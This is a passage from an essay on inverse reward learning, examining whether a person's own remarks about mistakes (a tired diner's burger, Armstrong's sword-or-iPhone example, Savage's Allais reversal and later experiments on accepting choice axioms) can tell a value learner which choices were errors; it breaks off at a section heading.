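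This splice is useless for judging Thursday's burger, which counts as what she wanted only because it had no label. Other splices would make both Thursday's burger and Monday's salad errors. Ten unlabelled dinners can be divided into errors and sound choices in 1,024 ways, and for each division some planner–reward pair fits the labels. This follows from the proof of the original theorem, which shows that the indifferent planner works with any reward function. Every reward function that agrees with the labels at the labelled choices therefore remains possible, whatever values it gives elsewhere. This is an extreme form of the failure in Armstrong's pessimistic scenario.

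Simplicity would eventually count against the spliced planner if the labels came from an outside expert and followed a simple pattern, but it doesn't when the labels are the diner's own remarks. With an expert's labels, the planner would need a list of the labelled choices. Picking out one evening among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a list of 20 takes up to 200, while a rule such as "slips when tired" stays the same length however many burgers it covers. The diner's remarks are part of π, so the planner needs no list. It can be anti-greedy wherever π goes on to call the choice a mistake, and that short instruction doesn't grow with the number of remarks. A learner that settled on this pair would conclude that her errors are exactly the choices she disowns, and it would count every burger she kept quiet about as a success.

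A label on one evening applies to another only if the learner treats the two as the same situation. If it describes each evening only as "tired" or "rested", then Tuesday and Thursday are the same situation, and the label on one covers both. But Armstrong and Mindermann's framework allows a situation to include the person's whole history, and then no two evenings are alike. The choice of description is itself a normative assumption. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong suggests that much of what people mean by rationality is logic plus a theory of which differences between situations don't matter. When the diner blames tiredness, she supplies part of that theory, but the learner then has to trust her explanation as well as her statement that she made a mistake.

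### A gift and a failed liar

Armstrong's own worked example, in *Normative assumptions: regret*, trusts a statement about an outcome instead of a choice. Someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". The person says "happy" after getting the sword and "unhappy" after getting the iPhone. Armstrong describes what the person wants with four weights, any of which may be negative:

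- α is the extra value of getting the sword instead of the iPhone.
- β is the extra value of saying "happy" instead of "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- γ is a further value of saying "happy" after getting the sword.
- δ is a further value of saying "happy" after getting the iPhone.

(This β is unrelated to the measure of reliability in the noisy-rationality formula.) At this stage, the words are meaningless sounds that the person may like or dislike making.

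Armstrong considers only two planners, one fully rational and one fully anti-rational, which always does the worst thing available. After the sword, saying "happy" is worth β + γ more than saying "unhappy", and after the iPhone it is worth β + δ more. A rational person who speaks as this one does must have β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0, which together give

γ ≥ −β ≥ δ.

For an anti-rational person both inequalities turn round:

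γ ≤ −β ≤ δ.

Neither line contains α. The gift came by chance, so nothing the person did bears on whether the sword was the better present.

Armstrong then assumes that the person's statements about being happy or unhappy are true. This adds α ≥ 0, so the person likes the sword at least as much as the iPhone. That helps a gift-giver, and it rules out the complete reversal of any account on which the person prefers the sword. But the rational and anti-rational planners both remain possible. With α = 1, β = 0, γ = 1 and δ = −1, the person is rational, likes the sword and likes to say so. With α = 1, β = 0, γ = −1 and δ = 1, the person is anti-rational, likes the sword just as much and wants to lie about both gifts, but always fails and tells the truth. The lie detector proposed in *Using lying to detect human values* would be little use here if it had learned to flag false statements, since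 this person never makes one.

Whether a system treats the person as a failed liar matters once it applies its conclusions to other choices. If the same person buys an umbrella, the rational account implies that they wanted it, and the anti-rational account implies that they didn't. A system that accepted the anti-rational account would be right about the sword but misread every purchase the person never talked about. It might also try to help the person lie, since that account implies that they want to.

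Armstrong's repair lets the person act to make the gift of a sword more or less likely, as well as talk about it. Someone who tries to get the sword and then claims to have wanted it looks rational, while someone who tries to avoid it and then makes the same claim looks anti-rational. With two kinds of decision, the learner must also consider mixed planners, such as one that is rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about describing them. Mixed planners are more complex because they treat the two kinds of decision differently, so a preference for simplicity counts against them, especially if the experiment is repeated in different versions and the person's efforts keep matching their words. The assumption about statements has already fixed the sign of the reward function, which simplicity could not do by itself.

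The repair also relies on the short list of planners that Armstrong began with, which doesn't include the indifferent planner. That planner, paired with any reward function that favours the sword, would fit every attempt and statement just as well.

Armstrong's caveat about context, that polite thanks may not be sincere, weakens the repair further. To allow for this, the rational account has to describe when the person speaks sincerely. It is then no longer simple, and an account with a well-placed bias may be just as short. Armstrong concedes that dependence on context "destroys the work of the simplicity prior" unless someone supplies a complicated description of when to trust regret. He still thinks the weaker assumption that stated regret is often correct is somewhat useful. He also suggests asking people whether the regret they expressed in a given situation was genuine, but this again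 means trusting what they say.

### Remarks that depend on how someone asks

Armstrong and Mindermann considered using people's own assessments of their rationality, but they argue that judgements about what counts as irrational contain many choices that could have gone another way. They cite a 1984 comparison by Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite experiments in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument, or judged their own values differently when the questions came in another order. A planner–reward pair that relied on such judgements would therefore carry information about the judge's culture, personality and past, and even about how someone had presented the issue. In their view, this prevents a learner from simply adopting a person's account of their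 own rationality.

The objection is that a person's statements can contradict each other, which is a stronger claim than that people are sometimes wrong. Suppose that on Wednesday morning the diner's sister asks about her health and then about last night's burger, and the diner calls it a mistake. Had the sister first asked what she had enjoyed that week, the diner would have said that the burger was just what she wanted. A complete policy specifies what she would say in every situation, so it includes both answers. If the designer assumes that all her statements are true, the shortfall of the same burger must be both above zero and equal to zero, which is impossible under any reward function. A learner given only the actual conversation avoids the contradiction, but its conclusion then depends on which question the sister asked first.

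The designer could give more weight to some conditions of asking than to others, or have the system learn how far to trust each kind of remark, but any such scheme needs another assumption about which of the diner's possible answers reflects her real view. This problem arises only when her remarks would change with the way she is asked. If she would call the burger a mistake whichever question came first, and after hearing the arguments on both sides, then her answers are consistent and the learner can use them as a label without contradiction. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases, so the diner might give the same mistaken verdict however she was asked.

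## What can "I chose badly because I was tired" mean?

In the calculations so far, the diner's sentence has meant that her decision on Tuesday fell short because she was tired. But in ordinary use, "badly" can refer to how she decided, how the dinner turned out, or a rule she broke by choosing the burger, whether her own rule or her listener's. A learner should draw different conclusions in each case.

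| What "badly" refers to | What follows about her wants (R) | What follows about her planner (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Her decision | Some other dish was worth more to her | It failed on Tuesday |
| The outcome, such as a stomach ache | She dislikes stomach aches | Nothing, since the order may have been sensible |
| A rule she accepts, such as no meat on weekdays | Keeping the rule is worth something to her | Nothing, unless the rule matters more to her than the burger did |
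| A rule her sister holds | Her sister's good opinion, or a quiet breakfast, is worth something to her | Nothing about how she orders dinner |

Only a remark about the decision is an error label in the sense used so far, meaning that the shortfall is above zero. It is easy to confuse with a remark about breaking her own rule. Suppose that on tired evenings a burger gives her 0.5 more pleasure than a salad, and keeping her rule is worth 0.3 to her. Breaking the rule then leaves her 0.2 better off, but she can still truthfully say she behaved badly. If the rule is worth 0.8 to her, breaking it leaves a shortfall of 0.3, and she can make the same remark. The learner can tell from the remark that the rule is worth more than zero to her, but needs to know whether it is worth more than 0.5.

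If the rule belongs to the diner's sister, the remark may be better evidence about the sister than about the diner, because it shows what the diner thinks her sister disapproves of.

### A sound bet that loses

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a man who is offered a prize for agreeing to look at some holiday property. He can take $200 for certain, or an 80 per cent chance of $300 and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. The gamble pays $240 on average, so if each dollar is worth about the same to him, taking it is the better decision and his shortfall is zero. If he takes it and gets nothing, he may well say "I chose badly" anyway.

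Suppose a learner treats this as an error label. If getting nothing is worth 0, the label means that

R($200) > 0.8 × R($300),

so the last $100 must add less than a quarter of what the first $200 is worth to him. Had the gamble paid off, he would have been glad he took it, and the learner would have concluded the opposite from the same choice made for the same reasons. It could reconcile the two conclusions only by supposing that his planner fails whenever the draw is about to go against him, which amounts to blaming him for not foreseeing it.

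Psychologists have names for parts of this distinction. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies*, by Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, connects regret with decisions that look wrong in retrospect, and disappointment with outcomes that fall below expectations. But regret also involves the outcome. *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* quotes a widely accepted definition of regret as self-blame that comes from comparing the present with what a different decision would have brought. *Regret in Decision Making* proposes that regret has two components, one about how the outcome compares and the other about having made a poor choice. The man who lost his bet has good reason to regret the outcome but no reason to think he chose badly.

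People have trouble judging a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey told 40 people about a man who chose between a certain $200 and a gamble. They gave the odds and asked people to rate the quality of his thinking from −30 to 30. When he gambled, the average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he took the $200. The average was then 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

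Knowing that outcomes are irrelevant doesn't seem to do much to stop people from judging decisions by them. In an earlier experiment on medical decisions, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the participants whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of that experiment with 692 people, each of whom read one version of a story about a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. Ratings of the decision to operate were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when the operation succeeded. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64. Both experiments concern other people's decisions. Someone judging their own decision may remember better what they knew at the time, though that would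 not stop the outcome from affecting their judgement.

A learner can avoid part of the problem by asking before the outcome is known. *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality* describes a four-year study in which researchers measured people's regret about their choice of screening test before the result came in. The researchers argue that regret at that stage more likely reflects how people decided, and they found that it was associated with less regular screening afterwards. The man with the prize could answer as soon as he had posted his choice, but the diner would have to answer between ordering and eating, while she was still tired.

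### A cause, an excuse or a plea for leniency

"Because I was tired" may simply report a cause, in which case the label also applies to other tired evenings. It may also be an excuse. In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin contrasts excuses with justifications. Someone who justifies an action accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. If you drop a tea tray, you might justify it by explaining that a row was about to break out and needed interrupting, or excuse it by explaining that there was a wasp.

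From a sincere justification, a learner can infer that the shortfall was zero, and from a sincere excuse, that it was above zero and that something interfered with the planner. The diner's sentence has the form of an excuse, but she could use the same fact as a justification: "I'd had an awful day and I deserved a burger." In that case, tiredness made the burger the best dinner available, as in the changing-wish account.

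Austin finds this ambiguity in pleas of provocation. A man who says he was provoked into hitting back may mean that rage overcame him, so that he was not really acting of his own accord, or that the insult entitled him to retaliate. Austin thinks it is genuinely uncertain which of these people mean. If the diner hasn't settled whether her tiredness impaired her choice or entitled her to the burger, a learner can't find the answer by interpreting her words more carefully.

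Even a sincere excuse leaves open what went wrong. Austin points out that different excuses refer to failures at different stages of acting, including taking in information, appreciating the situation, remembering one's principles, planning, and controlling the execution. Tiredness might make the diner misread the menu, overlook the cake waiting at home, forget a resolution, or say "burger" out of habit when she meant "salad". A clearer menu would help only with the misreading, and each explanation describes a different planner, who would make different errors on other evenings.

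In another of Austin's examples, a man means to shoot his own donkey but kills his neighbour's. Austin asks whether he should say he did it "by mistake" or "by accident". The natural answer is "by mistake" if he confused the two animals and "by accident" if he aimed at his own just before they moved, though Austin notes that people anxious to avoid blame will say almost anything. In a restaurant, the equivalent of the accident is a waiter bringing a diner the wrong burger. She didn't choose it, so a learner should leave it out of the record of her choices instead of labelling it an error.

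An excuse can be true, but people select which causes to mention, and they have good reason to. In a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Bernard Weiner and colleagues, someone posing as a fellow participant arrived 15 minutes late and either said that an exam had run over, admitted to having stopped to chat with friends, or gave no reason. The people kept waiting felt better about the latecomer, and thought more highly of the latecomer's character, when they heard the exam story than in the other two cases. Young children already understand this. Weiner and Handel (1985) asked children aged 5 to 12 to imagine breaking a promise to go to a friend's house. The children were more willing to admit to a flat bicycle tyre than to not having felt like going, and they expected the second reason to make the friend angrier.

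This selection distorts what a learner hears about causes. Suppose the diner makes 20 errors, ten because she is tired and ten because she can't be bothered to think about dinner. She mentions the cause of five of the errors due to tiredness, but only one of those due to indifference. All six explanations are true, but a learner that counted them would estimate that tiredness caused 83 per cent of her errors, when it caused 50 per cent.

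The admission may be conventional too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Too Late To Apologize* describes research on lateness at work in which about 70 per cent of participants who reported a late arrival at a meeting said the person had both apologised and offered an excuse. The diner's sentence has the same two parts. "I chose badly" may just be a polite way to begin, and if so, a learner shouldn't rely on it even if the tiredness was real.

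Someone who is mainly asking for leniency may change the stated cause to suit the listener. Juvonen and Murdock (1993) asked adolescents how they would explain failing an important exam to teachers, parents and popular classmates. The students wanted the adults to think they lacked ability and the classmates to think they hadn't studied. The instructions stressed the need to get along with each audience, so the experiment shows what the students expected to work, not what they would say unprompted. Still, a learner that heard only the explanation for adults would form a different view of the student's planner than one that heard only the explanation for classmates. If the diner's remark is a plea of this kind, the learner should conclude only that she wants leniency from her listener and expects tiredness to be an acceptable reason.

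The listener's tone also affects the explanation. Hodgins and Leibeskind (2003) expected harsh reproaches to draw more self-protective explanations than gentle ones. They cite earlier work in which American students recalled that hostile reproaches and hostile explanations occurred together. A sister who says "Burgers again?" may therefore get a less useful answer than one who asks how dinner was.

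### Credit for salads, excuses for burgers

People also explain their own successes and failures differently. *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) combined 266 studies of this tendency, called the self-serving bias. People were more likely to attribute good events than bad ones to lasting causes within themselves that affected many parts of their lives. The average difference was large, at 0.96 standard deviations.

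Suppose the diner says she orders salad because she looks after herself, and burgers because she is tired. A learner that accepts both explanations infers a lasting wish for salad and a temporary fault in the planner, which is the error account. But the self-serving bias could produce the same explanations if her wants changed with tiredness and she only thought of salad as the respectable choice.

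*Excuse Theory* (Mehlman and Snyder, 1985) distinguishes three ways to excuse a poor performance. People can suggest that most others would have done as badly, that they themselves do badly only at this task, or that they usually do better. "Because I was tired" is the third kind, since it implies that the diner chooses well when she is rested. That implication is the most flattering part of her remark, but it would also be useful to a learner, which needs at least one sound choice to rule out a planner that always picks the worst option.

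The 0.96 does not show how many explanations are false, because people usually try to succeed and so may be right to take more credit for success than blame for failure. A designer also can't apply one discount to everybody, because the difference varies between groups. Mezulis and colleagues found an average difference of 1.05 in samples from the United States and 0.30 in Asian samples. In a review of cross-cultural comparisons, Heine and Hamamura (2007) put it at 0.87 for Westerners, 0.52 for Asian Americans and −0.01 for East Asians. Among people with depression, Mezulis and colleagues found a difference of 0.21. *Decision Justification Theory in Depression* (2017) notes that depressed people also blame themselves more than healthy people do. A diner who becomes depressed might therefore start to blame herself for burgers she would once have excused, with no change in how she orders.

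### Tuesday evening and Wednesday morning

The diner may be sincere and still not be describing an error. On the changing-wish account, she got what she wanted on Tuesday evening and rejects that choice on Wednesday morning, once she is rested. Suppose a burger is worth 1 and a salad 0 by her wants when tired, and the reverse by her wants when rested. Her Tuesday order then falls short of the best option by 0 according to her wants while ordering, and by 1 according to her wants while speaking. Her orders and her remark are the same whichever set of numbers the learner uses, so choosing a set requires a normative assumption.

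A designer could compromise by giving the morning's numbers a weight w and the evening's numbers 1 − w. The burger is then worth 1 − w and the salad w, so choosing the burger is an error if w is more than a half. If her wish for a burger when tired is three times as strong as her wish for a salad when rested, choosing the burger is an error only if w is more than three quarters. Comparing the strength of the two wishes requires another assumption.

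There is a reasonable case for trusting the diner's judgment the next morning. By then she knows how she slept and how she felt after the burger, and she is calm and away from the smell of frying. Her extra information matters most for a first burger, or for any choice whose consequences surprised her. It matters less if she has eaten burgers on tired evenings for years, because she already knew on Tuesday how she would feel on Wednesday. She might have been too tired to recall it, but that is again a claim about her planner, and the learner can't assume it without assuming part of the answer.

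On the other hand, the diner no longer has Tuesday's appetite at breakfast. Skipping the burger would have been a sacrifice on Tuesday evening, when she was tired and hungry. Restraint is easy to recommend at breakfast because she would no longer be giving anything up.

Her remark at breakfast also isn't more trustworthy just because it came later. On Thursday evening, tired again, she might say, "I don't know why I bothered with salad last night." She would be looking back on Wednesday's salad, just as she looked back on Tuesday's burger at breakfast. Anyone who accepts the breakfast remark but dismisses Thursday's is trusting her because she was rested at breakfast. That assumes tiredness distorts her judgement rather than changing what she wants, which is what the learner was trying to find out.

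Later judgements can also disagree with one another. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* describes a theory that people regret things they did more in the short term and things they failed to do more in the long run. On Wednesday the diner might regret eating the burger, but at 80 she might regret the burgers she refused. One suggested reason is that people can repair the results of a mistaken action over time, but may not be able to make up for a missed opportunity. If so, some regrets fade because the damage has gone, and their fading isn't evidence of whether the decision was sound.

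Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* suggests how people decide which changes in a person's wants to respect. It adds two variants to the anchoring example, in which an irrelevant number raises a shopper's offer. If a compliment from the seller raises the offer instead, Armstrong places the case somewhere between a bias and rational behaviour. If the whole exchange, including the compliment, will be broadcast to the world, he considers the higher offer perfectly rational. Behaviour seems to count as a preference when it involves strong emotions or fits the stories people tell about themselves, while people dismiss small, isolated wants as quirks. The diner could see her burger as comfort after a hard day, a familiar story, or as an odd lapse by someone who eats well. Armstrong accepts that such stories are inconsistent and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently.

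### When she says nothing

People never mention most of their errors. The diner may not notice an error, may have nobody to tell, or may see no point in mentioning it. Like the children in Weiner and Handel's study, she may keep quiet because the true cause would be badly received. Luck can also hide errors. If people judge their own decisions by results, as they judge other people's, they are less likely to complain about a reckless bet that wins than about a sensible one that loses.

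Treating silence as approval can mislead the learner. Suppose that the diner eats 50 burgers on evenings when she is tired, that all of them are errors, and that she mentions 30 per cent of her errors. The learner receives 15 complaints, and on the other 35 mornings she says nothing. If each silence counts as approval, approvals outnumber complaints by more than two to one.

Ignoring the silent mornings doesn't solve the problem either. Fifteen complaints about 50 burgers could mean that all 50 were errors and she mentioned 30 per cent of them, or that only 15 were errors and she mentioned every one. To tell these cases apart, a learner needs an estimate of how often she speaks up when she has made a mistake, and it can't get one from the number of complaints.

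A person's silence about a choice is slightly more informative when she had an occasion to mention it. If the diner's sister asks how dinner was and the diner says only that the restaurant was busy, her failure to mention the burger means more than it would if nobody had asked. But some errors offer no such occasion. If she would have loved the soup but never orders it, nobody would expect her to say so at any particular time, and if regret over missed chances grows with time, she may not mention it for years.

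## Do people call their own inconsistent choices mistakes?

Researchers can show people two of their own choices that conflict and ask whether they want to keep both, rather than waiting for them to mention their errors. Unlike arithmetic problems, these choices have no correct answer to check against, so the only standard is which choices people still accept when they reconsider them.

### Savage's reversal

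The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice from axioms, which are rules of consistent choice. Under one of them, the sure-thing principle, circumstances in which two options give the same result shouldn't affect the choice between them. The economist Maurice Allais posed a problem that led Savage to break this rule. Savage describes it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) as a lottery with 100 tickets.

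| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage chose gamble 1 over gamble 2 and gamble 4 over gamble 3, as many people do. Gamble 1 would make him rich for certain. In the second pair, he would probably win nothing either way, so he chose the gamble with the bigger prize.

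No fixed set of values for the prizes can justify both choices, if he weights each prize by its probability. Write u for what an amount is worth to him. Both gambles in the first pair contain 0.89 × u($500,000), which cancels, so choosing gamble 1 means that

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.01 × u($0).

In the second pair 0.89 × u($0) cancels, and choosing gamble 4 means exactly the opposite.

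Savage noticed that both gambles in each pair pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and that the two pairs are identical on the first 11 tickets. So he asked himself whether he would rather have $500,000 outright or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the sure money, so he kept gamble 1 and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. In switching, he wrote, "I have corrected an error."

Savage's remark is unusually informative for a value learner because it identifies which choice he considered a mistake. The axiom alone implies that at least one of the two choices was an error, but not which one. Savage could have restored consistency by keeping gamble 4 and switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2, and his remark rules that out. But the remark counts as a correction only if the axiom fits what he wants. Allais defended the original pair of choices. If certainty is worth something in itself,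 gamble 1 has an advantage that neither gamble in the second pair has, and both original choices may have been right for him. Savage accepted the axiom. If a designer could count on other people to accept it too, the designer could get error labels from them that didn't depend on the designer's own idea of rationality.

### Arguing with people about their choices

In an early study, Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) had business executives make choices, read arguments for and against several axioms, and discuss them with him for about half an hour. Most of their choices agreed with the axioms either at the start or after the discussion. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, note that later researchers suspected he might have unintentionally steered the executives towards the axioms.

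In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the discussion with written arguments. People chose in problems like Allais's, read arguments for and against the axiom, and could then choose again. Few changed their choices to fit the axiom, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) that the study had only 29 subjects, who made hypothetical choices. In Slovic and Tversky's second experiment, people read the arguments before choosing. They rated the argument against the axiom as more convincing, yet most of them followed the axiom in Allais's problem. A learner that inferred their preferences from these ratings would have got most of those choices wrong.

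Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse repeated this kind of experiment in 2024 and 2025 with real money and many more people. Their participants often kept choices that broke the axiom, even after reading an argument against those choices. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, add that in both the 1974 study and its repetition, a systematic pattern of violations appeared only after people had read the arguments. The arguments may therefore have shaped the preferences they were supposed to reveal.

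Researchers who present arguments for and against an axiom also cannot check that the two sides are equally well written. Benjamin and colleagues raise this worry about all such experiments. People will seem to have made mistakes if the case for the axiom is better written, and to have meant their choices if the case against it is.

### Rules that people choose for themselves

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, say which rules they wanted to follow. The researchers then showed participants where they had broken those rules, without arguing with them.

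In the first stage, people saw 18 rules, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unspecified lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, they could let it make a choice for them or make the choice themselves. If someone accepted transitivity and later chose lottery A over B and B over C, the rule would automatically select A over C for them. Any of these decisions could determine their pay, so people had a reason to accept only rules they agreed with.

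Six of the rules were standard axioms, six were their opposites, and six were meaningless. Reversed transitivity, for example, gives C rather than A to someone who has chosen A over B and B over C. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the reversed rules as a control, because anyone who accepted rules to please the experimenters or to save effort should have accepted those too.

In the second stage, people made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked because they tend to produce violations. For example, someone might choose a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 40 per cent chance of $6 when a 20 per cent chance of $7 is also on offer, but choose the $6 lottery when it isn't. The $7 lottery is plainly worse than the $10 one, so it should make no difference, but the comparison can make the $10 lottery look better.

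In the third stage, people saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change a choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

On average, about 85 per cent of people accepted each axiom, and about 10 per cent accepted each reversed rule. Accepting an axiom didn't help people follow it. They broke the axioms they had accepted 30 per cent of the time, and the ones they had turned down 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. When they saw a violation of an axiom they had accepted, they changed the choice to fit it in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the axiom in 13 per cent and left the conflict in 37 per cent. In the few remaining cases, they changed both or made a change that still broke the axiom. The results varied a good deal between axioms:

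| Axiom | Violations | Changed the choice | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict | Changed the choice to fit the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option you didn't pick shouldn't change your pick | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% |
| Transitivity: choosing A over B and B over C requires choosing A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% |
| Consistency: the same question should get the same answer | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% |
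| Branch independence: changing a part that both lotteries share shouldn't change the choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% |
| Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options shouldn't change the choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% |
| Dominance: choose the lottery with the better chance of reaching every amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as mistakes because people revised them with more information than they had at first, but they don't claim that every violation is a mistake. They also suspect that tiredness explains some of the conflicts that people left unresolved. In a version of the experiment where turning down a rule cost $1, people left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at their last.

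The overall figure of 47 per cent depends on the mix of questions. The dominance questions produced 194 of the 468 violations, and without them the figure would be about 59 per cent.

### Two axioms out of six

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed these data in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026). The original test treated every revision as independent, although one person could make many, and it gave more weight to axioms with more questions. Bayle and colleagues corrected for this as far as the data allowed and compared each axiom with its own reversal. Across all six axioms together, people still changed their choices more readily to fit an axiom than to fit a reversed rule. When each axiom was tested separately, the difference was reliable only for independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. With the original method, it was also reliable for branch independence.

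The lack of a reliable difference is more informative for some axioms than for others. For consistency, people changed 79 per cent of violations to fit the axiom and 43 per cent to fit its reversal, but the second figure comes from only seven violations. For dominance, people were if anything more willing to change their choices to fit the reversed rule. For independence, the closest of the six axioms to Savage's principle, Nielsen and Rehbeck had already found in an online experiment with 500 people that they changed their choices in 31 per cent of violations of the axiom and 31 per cent of violations of its reversal.

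Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had accepted the axiom and broken it corrected 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the reversed rule. The difference was again reliable, but by the same measure the rates in the original laboratory experiment had been 71 and 17 per cent. The newer data are also harder to interpret because 78 per cent of people accepted the axiom and 51 per cent accepted its reversal. Many must therefore have accepted both, and they probably misunderstood at least one of them.

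Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for the other axioms. People may reject them, as the older experiments on Allais's problem suggest, or the axioms may be so complicated that people can't see the violation even when someone points it out. The second explanation would fit the low rates for dominance and independence, since both involve comparing or mixing probabilities. A learner would need to know which explanation is right, because an unrevised choice may not be a mistake if people reject the axiom, but if they can't see the violation, it may be a mistake they would disown if they understood it.

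### People who stand by the violation

Herweg and colleagues thought the design favoured the axioms, so they changed it. Their main experiment, with 237 people in Bonn, used four axioms and no reversed rules. They called the axioms "choice assistants" and let everyone revise everything, whether or not any choices conflicted.

They also chose lotteries that gave people a possible reason to break each axiom. In one question, a random number decides the prize under both options:

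| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of €30. The first gives a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent, so dominance requires choosing the first. But someone who takes the first may win nothing and find out that the second would have paid €30, whereas someone who takes the second can miss out on at most €21. A person who strongly dislikes regret could therefore prefer the second, and if R includes that dislike, the choice has no shortfall.

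Herweg and colleagues counted a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and making choices that fitted it, and as intentional if the person ended up not accepting the axiom and still breaking it. Of 948 person-axiom pairs, 59 per cent involved no violation and 25 per cent involved one that was clearly either intentional or a mistake. About 70 per cent of this second group were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes. The remaining 16 per cent of pairs involved a violation at some point but met neither definition.

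### Where the disagreement comes from

Part of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at revisions by people who had accepted an axiom before breaking it. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data in that way, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom:

| Axiom | Intentional, counting everyone | Intentional, counting only people who first accepted the axiom |
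|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Neither way of counting is neutral. Humphrey and Kruse object that the narrower count leaves out the people most likely to reject an axiom. But people who decline to let a rule choose for them haven't necessarily rejected it. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to hand over the choice.

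The wider count also treats inaction inconsistently. Suppose two people break transitivity and then change nothing in the last stage. If one declined the assistant at the start and the other accepted it, the first counts as an intentional violator and the second as unclear. Herweg and colleagues report that people had changed their minds about the axiom in only 29 per cent of the intentional cases. In most of the others, people could have been counted as intentional violators without changing anything. The 29 per cent are better evidence of deliberate rejection, because those people had accepted an axiom, seen what it required and then withdrawn their acceptance.

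The two groups must have differed in what they did, not just in how researchers counted it. In their 2024 version, Herweg and colleagues applied Nielsen and Rehbeck's count to another 112 people, who had seen the lotteries in the same plain format as the American students. These people changed their choices in 11 per cent of violations and dropped the axiom in 36 per cent, compared with 44 and 14 per cent for the Americans on the same four axioms. The new group never violated dominance, so the mix of axioms differed, but for each of the other three they were still more likely to drop the axiom than to change a choice.

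The choice of lotteries probably contributed. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's dominance questions offers these two:

- a 10 per cent chance of $2, a 5 per cent chance of $16 and an 85 per cent chance of $19
- a 5 per cent chance of $2, a 5 per cent chance of $3 and a 90 per cent chance of $19

The second lottery is better by the dominance rule, but someone comparing the two item by item may pick the first because it has $16 in the middle rather than $3. It's hard to think of a reason for wanting the first lottery, whereas a dislike of regret could justify breaking dominance in the German question. Violations of the same axiom can therefore be mostly slips or mostly deliberate, depending on which questions the researchers select. But regret can't be the whole explanation, because the 112 people in the plain format couldn't see which prizes went together, and most of their clearly classifiable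 violations were still intentional.

The reversed rules may also have raised acceptance in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study. Transitivity looks obviously sensible next to a rule that gives people the opposite of what they chose. Without that contrast, acceptance of the four axioms in Bonn ranged from 40 per cent for branch independence to 83 per cent for dominance, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's students accepted all six at rates between 82 and 90 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck also presented each violation separately and explained how the choices had broken the rule. Herweg and colleagues showed all the choices relevant to an axiom together and said only what the assistant would have picked. Someone who sees two violations of the same axiom side by side may conclude that they don't believe in it.

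The names of the axioms can mislead, because two different axioms are both called consistency. Nielsen and Rehbeck's requires people to give the same answer to the same question. The German study's requires people to treat two lotteries alike if they offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, even when the prizes are assigned to different random numbers. A person who cares about regret has a reason to break the German study's axiom but not Nielsen and Rehbeck's.

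The researchers changed many of these features at once, so nobody knows how much each contributed, except for the format of the lotteries. Herweg and colleagues varied the format separately, and it made little difference to the share of violations that were intentional.

### "I made a mistake" and "I changed what I want"

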